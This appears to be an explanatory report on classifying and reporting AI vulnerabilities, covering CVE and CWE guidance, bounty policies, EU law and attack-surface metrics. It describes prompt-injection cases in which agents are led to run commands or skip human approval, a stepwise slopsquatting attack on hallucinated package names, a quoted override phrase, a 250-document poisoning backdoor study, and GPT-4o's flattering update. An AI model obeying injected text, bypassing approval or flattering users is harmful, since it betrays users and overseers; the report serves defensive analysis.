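*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in the parts of generative AI systems, from training data and the splitting of text into tokens to the model's internal layers and user interfaces. Most of these classes differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws. Many can be only partly patched, because they come from the data, the architecture or the goals of training, and they can persist from one version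 of a model to the next. The report rates training data as the greatest overall risk, and also describes the interfaces where users and retrieved documents supply text as major points of exposure.

RAND calls "vulnerabilities" what NVIDIA calls statistical behaviour, but both recommend checking where data came from, monitoring, and adding safeguards to the surrounding system. RAND's 31 entries are classes, so they are closer to CWE entries than to CVE identifiers. A catalogue could list "the model can't reliably separate data from instructions" as a type of weakness and reserve CVE identifiers for products where somebody can exploit it. This seems the most workable arrangement, and it is roughly what the doubtful analysts at CERT/CC wanted.

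It would leave one gap, because a company building on a model that is unusually easy to manipulate would find no record of this under the model's name. Clear criteria for cataloguing AI-specific weaknesses don't yet exist, and Alhajjar and colleagues call for them.

A partial patch leaves some inputs that still work, and an attacker needs only one. Even if a supplier reports removing 90% of the inputs that make the email assistant misbehave, the vulnerability may still be open unless the supplier has also limited what the assistant can do when it fails.

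### The unfinished guidance

The CVE Program has been trying to write guidance on AI since 2024. Its AI working group grew out of a couple of extra meetings, and board members asked whether they were supposed to have voted on it (CVE Program, 2024). By January 2025, the group was drafting a document on when AI-related problems should receive identifiers (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). It also asked its members which specific cases deserved one, and the CVE Program (2025) described the results as "surprisingly mixed".

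By the summer, the group was preparing a playbook for sorting reports. The CVE Program expected a first draft by 7 July, and the group presented a draft to the program's board on 1 October 2025. The draft covered issues such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group told the board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities precisely from weaknesses and exploits, and whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

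As of December 2026, no final version appears to be public. The revision history of the August 2026 rules lists no change specific to AI, though the clause on imperfect defences has new wording. Meanwhile, CNAs have more reports to judge. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on using AI to *find* vulnerabilities, which attracted more than 700 registrations. Participants complained about duplicates, false positives and hallucinated reports.

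Gaps in the guidance lead to disputes. In January 2026, the CVE Board discussed a case, which may not have involved AI, where one CVE Numbering Authority didn't regard an issue as a vulnerability and another published a record for it. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* note that such decisions can be ambiguous when the guidance doesn't clearly cover the situation. Such ambiguity will probably be common for AI products.

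### Flaws that nobody exploits

Some harmful behaviour fails the CVE test even if a CNA reads the rules generously. For example, a biased model can treat people unfairly without anybody exploiting it. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed a wider term, *flaw*, for any unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design.

To make this usable, they want developers to document intent and scope in an extended model card, a standard description published with a model. The scope could later expand to include common uses the developer did not foresee. An independent panel would settle disputes, because a developer can dismiss a valid report as normal statistical variation, and someone reporting a flaw can present a few normal mistakes as a scandal.

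Cattell and colleagues don't want every mistake reported as a flaw. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so reporting one missed message is of little use, and even thousands of such reports might only lead to an update of the training data. But a report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable. Some outputs, however, are so unacceptable to a developer that even a single occurrence is worth reporting.

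In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and began to withdraw it within days. Under the CVE rules, this was not a vulnerability. There was no attacker, nobody gained access to anything, and the service stayed available. The update made the model worse, but OpenAI had authorised it, and in security only an unauthorised change damages integrity.

Whether the model's flattery was a flaw in Cattell and colleagues' sense depends on what counts as OpenAI's intent. OpenAI didn't want such a flattering model, but Cattell and colleagues include "expected performance metrics" in a model's intent, and the update had done well in OpenAI's formal evaluations. If the model card had listed only the metrics from those evaluations, the model would have looked fine. For the flattery to count as a flaw, the card would have needed a statement about flattery, and somebody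 would have had to show that the rate of flattery had risen across many conversations, since a single flattering answer proves little.

The word "unexpected" is also a problem because developers expect hallucinations and jailbreaks, so a strict reader could exclude both. A slightly broader definition of "flaw" is more useful: a condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker. Under this definition, all vulnerabilities are flaws, but some flaws, such as GPT-4o's flattery, are not vulnerabilities.

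The episode also shows that whether a flaw can be patched has little to do with whether it counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI could undo the flattering update in days, but the update was never a vulnerability. Prompt injection can clearly create vulnerabilities, even though nobody can fully remove the behaviour that makes it possible.

### The GitLab prompt injection

*Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between vulnerability disclosure and AI security, argues that applying existing methods from either AI reporting or cybersecurity is "doomed to fail". A case at GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track their work, suggests this is too pessimistic for at least some prompt injections.

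GitLab's users describe bugs and tasks in "issues", which can be private. In February 2025 the company published CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, according to GCVE's *CWE 1427*. The record lists the affected versions as 16.0 up to the releases that fixed the flaw (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2). A researcher had reported it through GitLab's bug bounty programme. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* rates its severity as medium (6.4) because an attack was complicated and required an account, though the possible damage to confidentiality and integrity was high.

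This is an easy case under the rules because the security impact was clear, the attacker did more than get past a filter, and users could remove the vulnerability by upgrading. The record lists GitLab's product as affected, and NVIDIA would also assign the vulnerability to the product.

The record also assigns the problem to weakness class CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The class covers products that build prompts from outside data so that the model can't distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. "Neutralization" comes from web security, where software makes dangerous characters harmless before passing text on. The idea fits language models imperfectly, because although software can remove the special markers that separate the parts of a prompt, an ordinary English sentence can also be an instruction, and there is no list of dangerous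 sentences to remove.

The boundaries of CWE-1427 are also loose. According to guidance reproduced by CIRCL, a different class may be more suitable for jailbreaks, or when a product builds prompts from third-party sources that it shouldn't have trusted. CNAs use CWE-1427 for such cases anyway. One of the 19 records that GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed under it by mid-October 2026 concerns MoviePilot, an open-source program whose AI agent reads web pages and data about downloads. An attacker can plant text in either that leads the agent to run commands on the user's computer, and even to set the option that confirms a dangerous command.

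Several of these vulnerabilities have conventional fixes. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents, was supposed to ask for a person's approval before running Python code. A crafted prompt could make the agent call the Python tool through another tool, with a setting that turned off the approval request. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.5. The record doesn't include any change to make a model less susceptible to crafted prompts, and users didn't need one to close this route.

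Closing one route doesn't remove the weakness. In October 2026 GitLab published another record in the same class, CVE-2026-96893, for a vulnerability that one of its own employees had discovered. A logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly cause commands to run under other people's names. The vulnerability was rated 7.3 (high), and GitLab again released corrected versions. The two records describe separately fixable vulnerabilities with the same type of cause, which is how CVE and CWE are supposed to work together. An assessor who sees that GitLab patched the first vulnerability should still expect others of the same type.

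### Invented package names

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in public registries. AI coding tools sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. At first this is an ordinary, harmless error, because the installation fails.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist. The average was about 5% for commercial models and about 22% for open ones. More recent models have rates below the overall figure, but *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found that they still invent some names.

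For an attacker, repetition matters more than the average rate. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each of them ten more times. 43% of the invented names came back in all ten runs, while 39% never came back. This makes an attack possible:

1. The attacker asks a popular model many ordinary programming questions and collects the invented names that recur.
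2. The attacker registers one of these names and publishes malicious code under it.
3. Somebody else asks a similar question, and the model recommends the same name.
4. The installation now succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on that person's computer.

If N people ask the question, the model gives the attacker's chosen name with probability r, and a share s of those who see it install the package, then

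expected victims = N × r × s

With 1,000 people, r = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the attacker can expect 400 victims. If the model picked evenly from a million invented names, r would be one in a million and the expected number of victims would be 0.0005. The model would be wrong just as often, but the attacker couldn't know which name to register. An error that changes every time, like the wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues collected, is hard to exploit.

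An r of 0.8 is plausible for the most persistent names. A name with less than about a 74% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten runs in fewer than one test in 20. But Spracklen and colleagues repeated identical prompts, and real programmers word their questions differently, so r is probably lower in practice.

When a model invents a package name and an attacker registers a malicious package under it, the strongest case for a vulnerability is a coding agent that installs whatever its model names. The agent turns the invented name into running code, and its developer can fix this without changing the model, for instance by limiting the agent to approved packages. Checking that a package exists would not be enough, because it does exist once an attacker has registered the name. The malicious package itself is not a vulnerability, because the CVE rules exclude general-purpose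 malicious code. The model's tendency to invent names is a flaw, but a chatbot that only mentions a package gives an attacker no access until a person installs it.

A flaw can become a vulnerability without any change in the model's behaviour. The CVE rules let CNAs recognise new vulnerabilities when circumstances change, as when faster computers make an old cipher insecure. Spring and colleagues cite an argument by their co-author Householder that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until somebody invented the aeroplane. A coding agent that installs packages whose names it made up is in a similar position once attackers learn to register those names.

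## How companies, registries and laws sort reports

When the finance manager discovers that the unpublished figures went to Northgate, somebody has to report it, usually before anyone knows the cause. Most recipients accept only certain kinds of problem, so a report that is urgent to one can be out of scope for another. A company's security team may take only vulnerabilities, an incident database collects reports of harm, and a regulator can demand reports only on what the law lists.

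### Twelve reporting systems and three questions

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. They include forms from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and security coordinators such as CERT/CC, as well as public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers cases from the news media. The three companies' security forms accept only vulnerabilities in their own products. The US cybersecurity agency CISA accepts only security incidents, while the AI Incident Database accepts incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities involving any company's systems. The shortest form has seven fields and the longest has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

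Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so someone who finds a trick that works on several companies' models may have to fill in a form for each. Engineers also need to know which version and mode of a model was involved and how the person reached it, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products.

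Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, incident databases and companies that run bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws). Security researchers also tried early prototypes of a new form by reporting real flaws they had found. People who file reports wanted a short form, and people who receive them wanted more detail. The finished form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in total. It uses three opening questions to decide which fields to show:

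1. Has the flaw already caused harm, for instance to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
2. Could somebody with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form stops the normal submission and directs the person to specialised authorities, because merely possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The first two answers sort everything else into four types of report. The natural way to match them is:

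| | Somebody with bad intent could use it | Nobody with bad intent could use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has happened** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

This works well for clear cases. If an overnight update shifts the assistant's address column and the figures go to the wrong addresses, that is a real-world incident. If a researcher shows in a test that hidden text can redirect the assistant's messages, that is a vulnerability.

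Other cases fit badly. The second question covers anything somebody *could* do, whether or not anybody did it, so Northgate's routine notice and the hidden line in the attachment both lead to a security incident report, although only the hidden line was an attack. This is fine for the engineers, who have to repair the same weakness either way, but it would mislead anyone counting attacks. The question also sets no minimum for how plausible an attack must be. An attacker might exploit the assistant's confusion of namesakes by getting a second Anna Keller into the contacts list, so a reporter might answer yes after careful thought but no in a hurry.

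Research demonstrations are hard to classify under the first question. The sample report in "FLARE-AI" describes researchers who recovered the final layer of some OpenAI models through ordinary programming features. It lists the method of detection as "testing" but also records real-world harm. There is some basis for recording harm, since confidential numbers did leave the company, but a database that accepts this answer would count a demonstration alongside thefts.

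Silent failures are also hard to classify, because the reporter may not know whether anyone was harmed. Testers of the prototypes complained that "unknown" options were missing. Longpre and colleagues say they addressed this, but they still describe the two classifying questions as yes-or-no. Their definition of an incident also includes policy violations, while the question mentions only harm. If Northgate deleted the figures unread, the case would count as an incident under the definition but arguably not under the question.

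### What AI vendors accept

Many companies that sell AI products don't tell outsiders which AI problems they want to hear about. Researchers examined the public vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which they selected using the market-research firm Gartner's product categories. They coded the contents of each policy, traced changes from 2018 to August 2025, and compared the results with about 320 recorded AI incidents and 260 academic papers. They sorted the vendors into three groups:

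- 46 vendors (17%) were *proactive*. Their policies mentioned AI problems and explained how to report them, although eight of these vendors only pointed to a separate channel without rewards.
- 115 vendors (44%) were *silent*. They had a policy, but it said nothing specific about AI vulnerabilities.
- 103 vendors (39%) were *restrictive*. Seven refused reports about AI, and the other 96 had no disclosure channel that the researchers could find.

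The label "restrictive" is slightly misleading because nearly everyone in the group lacked a reporting channel. Companies may also fix AI vulnerabilities that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had no mention of them in its policy but had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

Where policies did mention AI, acceptance depended heavily on how they described the problem. Policies accepted 91% of the problems they defined by a broken security guarantee, such as access to another customer's data. They accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14 mentions, jailbreaks in 3 of 11, and hallucinations in 1 of 7. Policies most often excluded problems because the reporter could show no security impact or because the model was behaving as expected. Someone who gets an assistant to reveal another customer's mail should therefore say so in the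 report's title instead of writing "jailbreak".

The recorded incidents differed considerably from the problems the policies emphasized. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted such content problems as vulnerabilities. Several large vendors wrote at length about model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model answer wrongly), which together accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

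This mismatch is real but easy to exaggerate. Like other public incident records, these over-represent conspicuous failures relative to security holes that a company fixed quietly. A vulnerability policy is also only one way for a company to hear about harm. But if a vendor excludes biased or false answers from its policy and offers no other channel, outsiders have nowhere to report a large share of what goes wrong.

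### The rules at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers, dated 20 November 2025, covers technical vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability (OpenAI, 2025). It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels. The company aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days.

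OpenAI will generally assign CVE identifiers for software it distributes, but not for problems on its own servers. For an online service, this rule may matter more than the exclusion of jailbreaks, because OpenAI can repair a serious flaw on its servers without adding a public record to the CVE list. Microsoft, by contrast, assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its office assistant even though customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* describes the flaw, which could have exposed sensitive data. Comparing the two companies' CVE counts would therefore reveal little about whose assistant is safer.

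In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers attacks in which somebody else's text hijacks a user's agent to do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological risks. The safety and security teams can move reports between their two programmes.

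A minimum success rate makes reports easier to confirm, but it is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a hidden line redirects the email assistant only 20% of the time. It would fail OpenAI's test, but an attacker who sends five such attachments would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

if the attempts are independent. Anyone who can send one attachment can usually send five.

Kotsovinos and Flynn's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (2025) announced Google's dedicated AI reward programme as part of a wider security effort. The programme's rules look contradictory at first. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two prompt injections among the qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home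 unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of somebody's email to the attacker.

The two accounts agree if Google judges a report by what the attack achieves. SecurityWeek's list of accepted problems includes changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval, and theft of a model's parameters. A prompt injection that only produces objectionable text achieves none of these, so Google wants people to report it through the product's feedback function. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes earlier confusion too, quoting two of Google's security managers who admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear".

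Microsoft began publishing a severity scale for AI vulnerabilities in 2023, with *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. Microsoft now rates a prompt injection by its consequences. If an attacker can steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges, the flaw is "critical" when the victim doesn't have to do anything and "important" when the victim has to click on something. Microsoft doesn't count extracting the system prompt as a vulnerability.

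Microsoft lists content problems separately and marks them as in or out of scope, without a severity rating. The list includes hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and unfair treatment of a demographic group. It also includes false or misleading content "created with the intent to deceive", a test that is hard to apply to hallucinations because nobody intends them.

Even within one company, a flaw can have two severity ratings. In 2026 researchers at the security firm Varonis showed that one click on a link could let an attacker steal emails and files through Microsoft's Copilot search. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale, but that the flaw scored 6.5, or medium, under the industry's common scoring system. Microsoft's AI table would suggest "important" for a theft that takes one click, but the company treats the table as a guideline and also considers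 how easy the attack is.

### Errors, attacks and incidents in EU law

The companies can change their categories whenever they like. In EU law the categories create duties, and two laws matter most here.

The AI Act places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or banks use to assess credit. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. One requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Another requires resilience to unauthorised outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change the system's use, outputs or performance.

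Article 73 of the EU AI Act sorts incidents by outcome instead of cause. It requires providers of high-risk systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Both ordinary errors and attacks can cause any of these. As adopted in 2024, the article gives providers up to 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less for deaths and disrupted infrastructure.

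The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, whether or not they contain AI. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report *actively exploited* vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national computer-security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for these duties.

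The National Law Review reports that an amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices, Leaseurope gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 15. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also postponed, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. For now, the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities therefore has more practical effect than the duty to report serious AI accidents.

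### Sorting one wrong message

Suppose a hidden line in an attachment made the email assistant send the quarter's figures to Northgate, and investigators have good evidence that someone planted the line on purpose. Suppose also, for comparison, that each company's rules applied to the assistant.

| Scheme | Label | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Security incident | Developers, coordinators and databases that the reporter selects | None |
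| AI Incident Database | Incident | The public, most likely after news coverage | None |
| OpenAI's CVE policy | Security vulnerability, but generally no CVE identifier if the flaw is on the company's servers | OpenAI's security team | Acknowledgement within three business days, as an aim |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Third-party prompt injection, if it works at least half the time | Safety and security bounty teams | None announced |
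| Google's AI rewards | Leak of sensitive data | Google's bounty team | None announced |
| Microsoft's AI classification | Prompt injection, critical or important | Microsoft Security Response Center | None in the classification |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No reportable incident, because an ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk | Nobody | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability | National response team and ENISA | Early warning within 24 hours |

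The last row applies only if the Cyber Resilience Act covers the assistant. It probably does if the supplier sells an app that depends on the supplier's own servers, but a service that people use only through a web browser may fall outside it. Microsoft's rating is also debatable, because it depends on whether the manager's ordinary request to send the figures counts as "user interaction".

Now suppose the cause was Northgate's routine notice. The message and the weakness are the same, and FLARE-AI's questions still lead to a security incident report. But no malicious actor has exploited anything, so the 24-hour duty doesn't apply. A researcher could still claim a bounty by showing that an attacker could deliberately cause what the notice caused by accident.

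If the overnight update caused the mistake, it counts as a real-world incident in FLARE-AI, and the bounty programmes have little reason to pay for it. The Cyber Resilience Act might still apply, because it separately requires reports of severe incidents that affect a product's security. A glitch that sent many customers' confidential messages to strangers could arguably qualify even without an attacker.

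If the assistant merely chose the wrong Anna Keller, hardly any of these schemes would cover the error, even though the firm has lost the same figures to the same company. The error has no obvious place in the bounty rules, Microsoft's content list concerns what a model generates and not where an assistant sends it, and neither EU law clearly requires anyone to report it. The manager can complain to the supplier or submit the case to a general database. If the attachment reader silently skipped the page with the accountant's new address, the manager may not know there is anything to report.

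A supplier that fears liability may be tempted to call an accident an attack. The 24-hour duty creates the opposite incentive, because a supplier that called an attack a misunderstanding would avoid having to send an urgent notification. Regulators should therefore ask when the supplier first had the evidence, as well as when it chose a label.

### Broad intake and narrow queues

The best argument for one broad intake is that reporters rarely know the cause of a problem. The finance manager can see that an address is wrong, but not whether hidden text, a damaged column or a skipped page caused the error. If a form accepts only vulnerabilities, the manager has to work out the cause before reporting the problem. Broad intake also catches problems that seem minor one at a time. If 500 people from different offices reported that the system had confused two people with the same name, that would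 suggest the product needs a confirmation step.

The argument is stronger when several developers' systems share a weakness. FLARE-AI can send one machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and databases. A researcher who had to contact each of them separately might tire and inform only one developer, leaving the others exposed.

Security teams still have good reasons to keep their queues narrow. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company excluded jailbreaks from rewards. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it, the supply of jailbreaks may be infinite, and it is hard to decide whether two are the same when only the first reporter gets paid. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also distinguishes a security loophole, which needs a fix, from a risk inherent in a useful feature, where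 the company has to limit misuse at scale. Fixing loopholes and limiting misuse may require different skills, and a large number of reports about rude answers could delay a report that has a 24-hour deadline.

A company can have both if it separates the intake from the queues. It can accept every report in one place, and its own staff can then pass each one to the right team. OpenAI does a little of this when it moves reports between its two bounty programmes. The cost is that the sorting will sometimes go wrong. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 reports a week, of which 20 describe real vulnerabilities. If the sorting step recognises 95% of those and mistakenly forwards 5% of the rest, the security team receives

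(20 × 0.95) + (980 × 0.05) = 68 reports

This is much better than reading all 1,000, but one real vulnerability a week ends up with a team that isn't looking for it. Random checks of the reports sent to other teams would show how often this happens.

FLARE-AI's benefits remain largely unproven. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and sorting speed to future research. They describe it as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, so a manufacturer required to notify ENISA would still have to do so separately.

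Broad sharing also creates a security risk, because a collection of unpatched flaws is useful to attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports by default and by letting the reporter choose who receives them. But each additional recipient could leak the details, so someone with a working attack should probably report it first to the affected developers and a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and to the public databases once there is a fix.

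## Why the attack surface of an AI product is hard to bound

These reporting schemes help only after somebody has found a weakness. Both the supplier of the email assistant and a firm deciding whether to buy it need to estimate the risk before then. Security engineers usually start by mapping the attack surface, the ways in and out that an attacker could use. They can map it fairly well for ordinary software, and even measure it.

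### Counting the ways in

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's "attack opportunities" instead of its bugs, because a bug count depends on how hard people have looked. A network port that accepts connections from strangers is an opportunity even if nobody has found a bug behind it. The measure is relative, meant to show whether one version of a system is more exposed than another.

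Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later turned the idea into a formal metric. An engineer makes three lists:

- the entry and exit points, which are the functions that receive data from outside or send it out
- the channels that connect the system to the outside, such as network connections
- the stored data that an attacker could write and the system later reads, or the reverse, such as files and database records

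Each item then gets a damage potential, d, and an effort, e. A function that runs with an administrator's privileges can do more damage than one with an ordinary user's, and a function behind a login takes more effort to reach than one open to anybody. The attack surface is three totals:

( Σ d(m) ÷ e(m), Σ d(c) ÷ e(c), Σ d(i) ÷ e(i) )

where m stands for the entry and exit points, c for the channels and i for the stored items.

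On an invented scale from 1 to 10, the function that receives messages in an ordinary mail program has a damage potential of 2, since it only files and displays text, and an effort of 1, because anyone can send an email. A function that deletes whole mailboxes has a damage potential of 10 but an effort of 5, because only administrators can call it. Dividing damage potential by effort gives 2 for each function, so each adds 2 to the first total. An engineer can use these numbers to decide what to switch off or put behind a login, but they don't show whether either function has a bug, and a program with a small attack surface can still have a disastrous one.

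The metric assumes someone can complete the lists, which is realistic when the entry points are functions in source code. It also assumes that code and data are separate. The mail program's code determines what happens to a message, so an engineer can read the receiving function and judge its damage potential. If the message could determine what the program does next, reading the function would not be enough.

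### The email assistant before and after

Suppose the supplier had sold that ordinary mail program for years before adding a model to it.

| Way in or out | Ordinary mail program | With the AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | The program files and displays the text, and a person may believe it. | The model also reads the text and may act on it. |
| Attachment | A malformed file may exploit a bug in the viewer. | The same, and any text in the file, visible or not, may reach the model. |
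| Contacts and calendar | The program looks up an address or a date. | The model also reads notes and invitations that outsiders wrote. |
| Web pages | A page opens when the user clicks a link. | The assistant searches the web and reads pages that nobody at the firm chose. |
| Memory | None | Notes from one conversation influence later ones. |
| Other suppliers' tools | None | Each tool's description and results enter the prompt. |
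| Other companies' agents | None | A customer's agent can write to the assistant. |
| Training data | None | Strangers wrote much of the text that shaped the model. |
| Ways out | Messages that the user sends | Also messages the assistant sends, its web searches, and links or images in its answers |

The new rows make the list longer, but the first row is the bigger problem for the metric. The code of the function that receives messages may not have changed, but a message can now lead the assistant to send files. The function's damage potential has therefore risen from 2 to perhaps 9, while the effort is still 1, and an engineer who compared its old and new code would not see the increase.

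### Text that can act as an instruction

SQL injection is a similar problem that programmers have solved. It occurs when a website builds a database command partly from text that a visitor typed, and the visitor typed SQL instead of, say, a name. Developers prevent this with a *parameterised query*, which sends the database a command with a gap in it. The database parses the command before the visitor's text goes into the gap as a value, so no wording can turn that text into a command.

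In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a blog post by David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warned against stretching the comparison between the two. A prompt has no separate place for untrusted text. The developer's instructions and the stranger's text reach the model as one run of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. In the post's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

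Developers can train a model to prioritize their own instructions, or mark outside text so the model is less likely to obey it. Both methods reduce the number of successful attacks. But as David C points out, they add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't inherently make one, so prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

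In the post, David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but it may always be possible to trick a language model. If the model can call tools, David C recommends assuming that an attacker could do as much damage as they could with direct access to those tools. This rule can be used to set d in Manadhata and Wing's metric, but it is harsh, because every piece of text the assistant reads then gets the damage potential of the assistant's most dangerous tool.

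Counting the model's resistance as extra effort for the attacker does little to fix the metric. If a model ignores 99 injections out of 100, an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average, and emails cost almost nothing to send. The 99% also applies only to the wordings that somebody tested, and another wording might work every time.

### More inputs than anyone can test

The number of possible wordings is easy to calculate. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly 100 tokens long is

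100,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰

There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, the length of a short email. A computer that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ prompts to test.

The number of possible inputs can't fully explain why an AI product's attack surface is hard to bound. A search box that accepts 100 printable characters has about 10¹⁹⁸ possible contents, yet engineers test search boxes every day. They can do this because they can read the code and divide the inputs into groups, such as empty, too long, or containing a quotation mark. The code treats everything in a group alike, so a few tests per group cover many possible inputs.

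Nobody knows which inputs a language model will treat alike. Two sentences that mean the same thing to a reader can get different responses, as Ganesh and Shokri found with reworded questions. A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" covers only that phrase, which an attacker can reword in countless ways.

Testers therefore have to sample, and they can't easily tell how much of the attack surface a sample covers. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that many of the successful attacks found by a red team (people or programs that attack a product to test it) may be the same attack repeated. Training on more injection attacks even left agents easier to hijack. Suppose a red team reports 5,000 successful attacks on the email assistant, and 4,900 of them use one trick. Blocking that trick would remove 98% of the findings, but the supplier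 would have learned nothing about tricks the team never tried.

### Training data as a way in

An attack on an AI product can begin before the product exists. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which anyone can add to, so an attacker could publish documents designed to plant a backdoor in models later trained on them.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

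The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each of these documents had ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

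The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly garbled output, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, an attacker would have had to supply 260 million of its 260 billion tokens. At the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document, that is

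260,000,000 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

or about 600 times as many as were enough in the experiment.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

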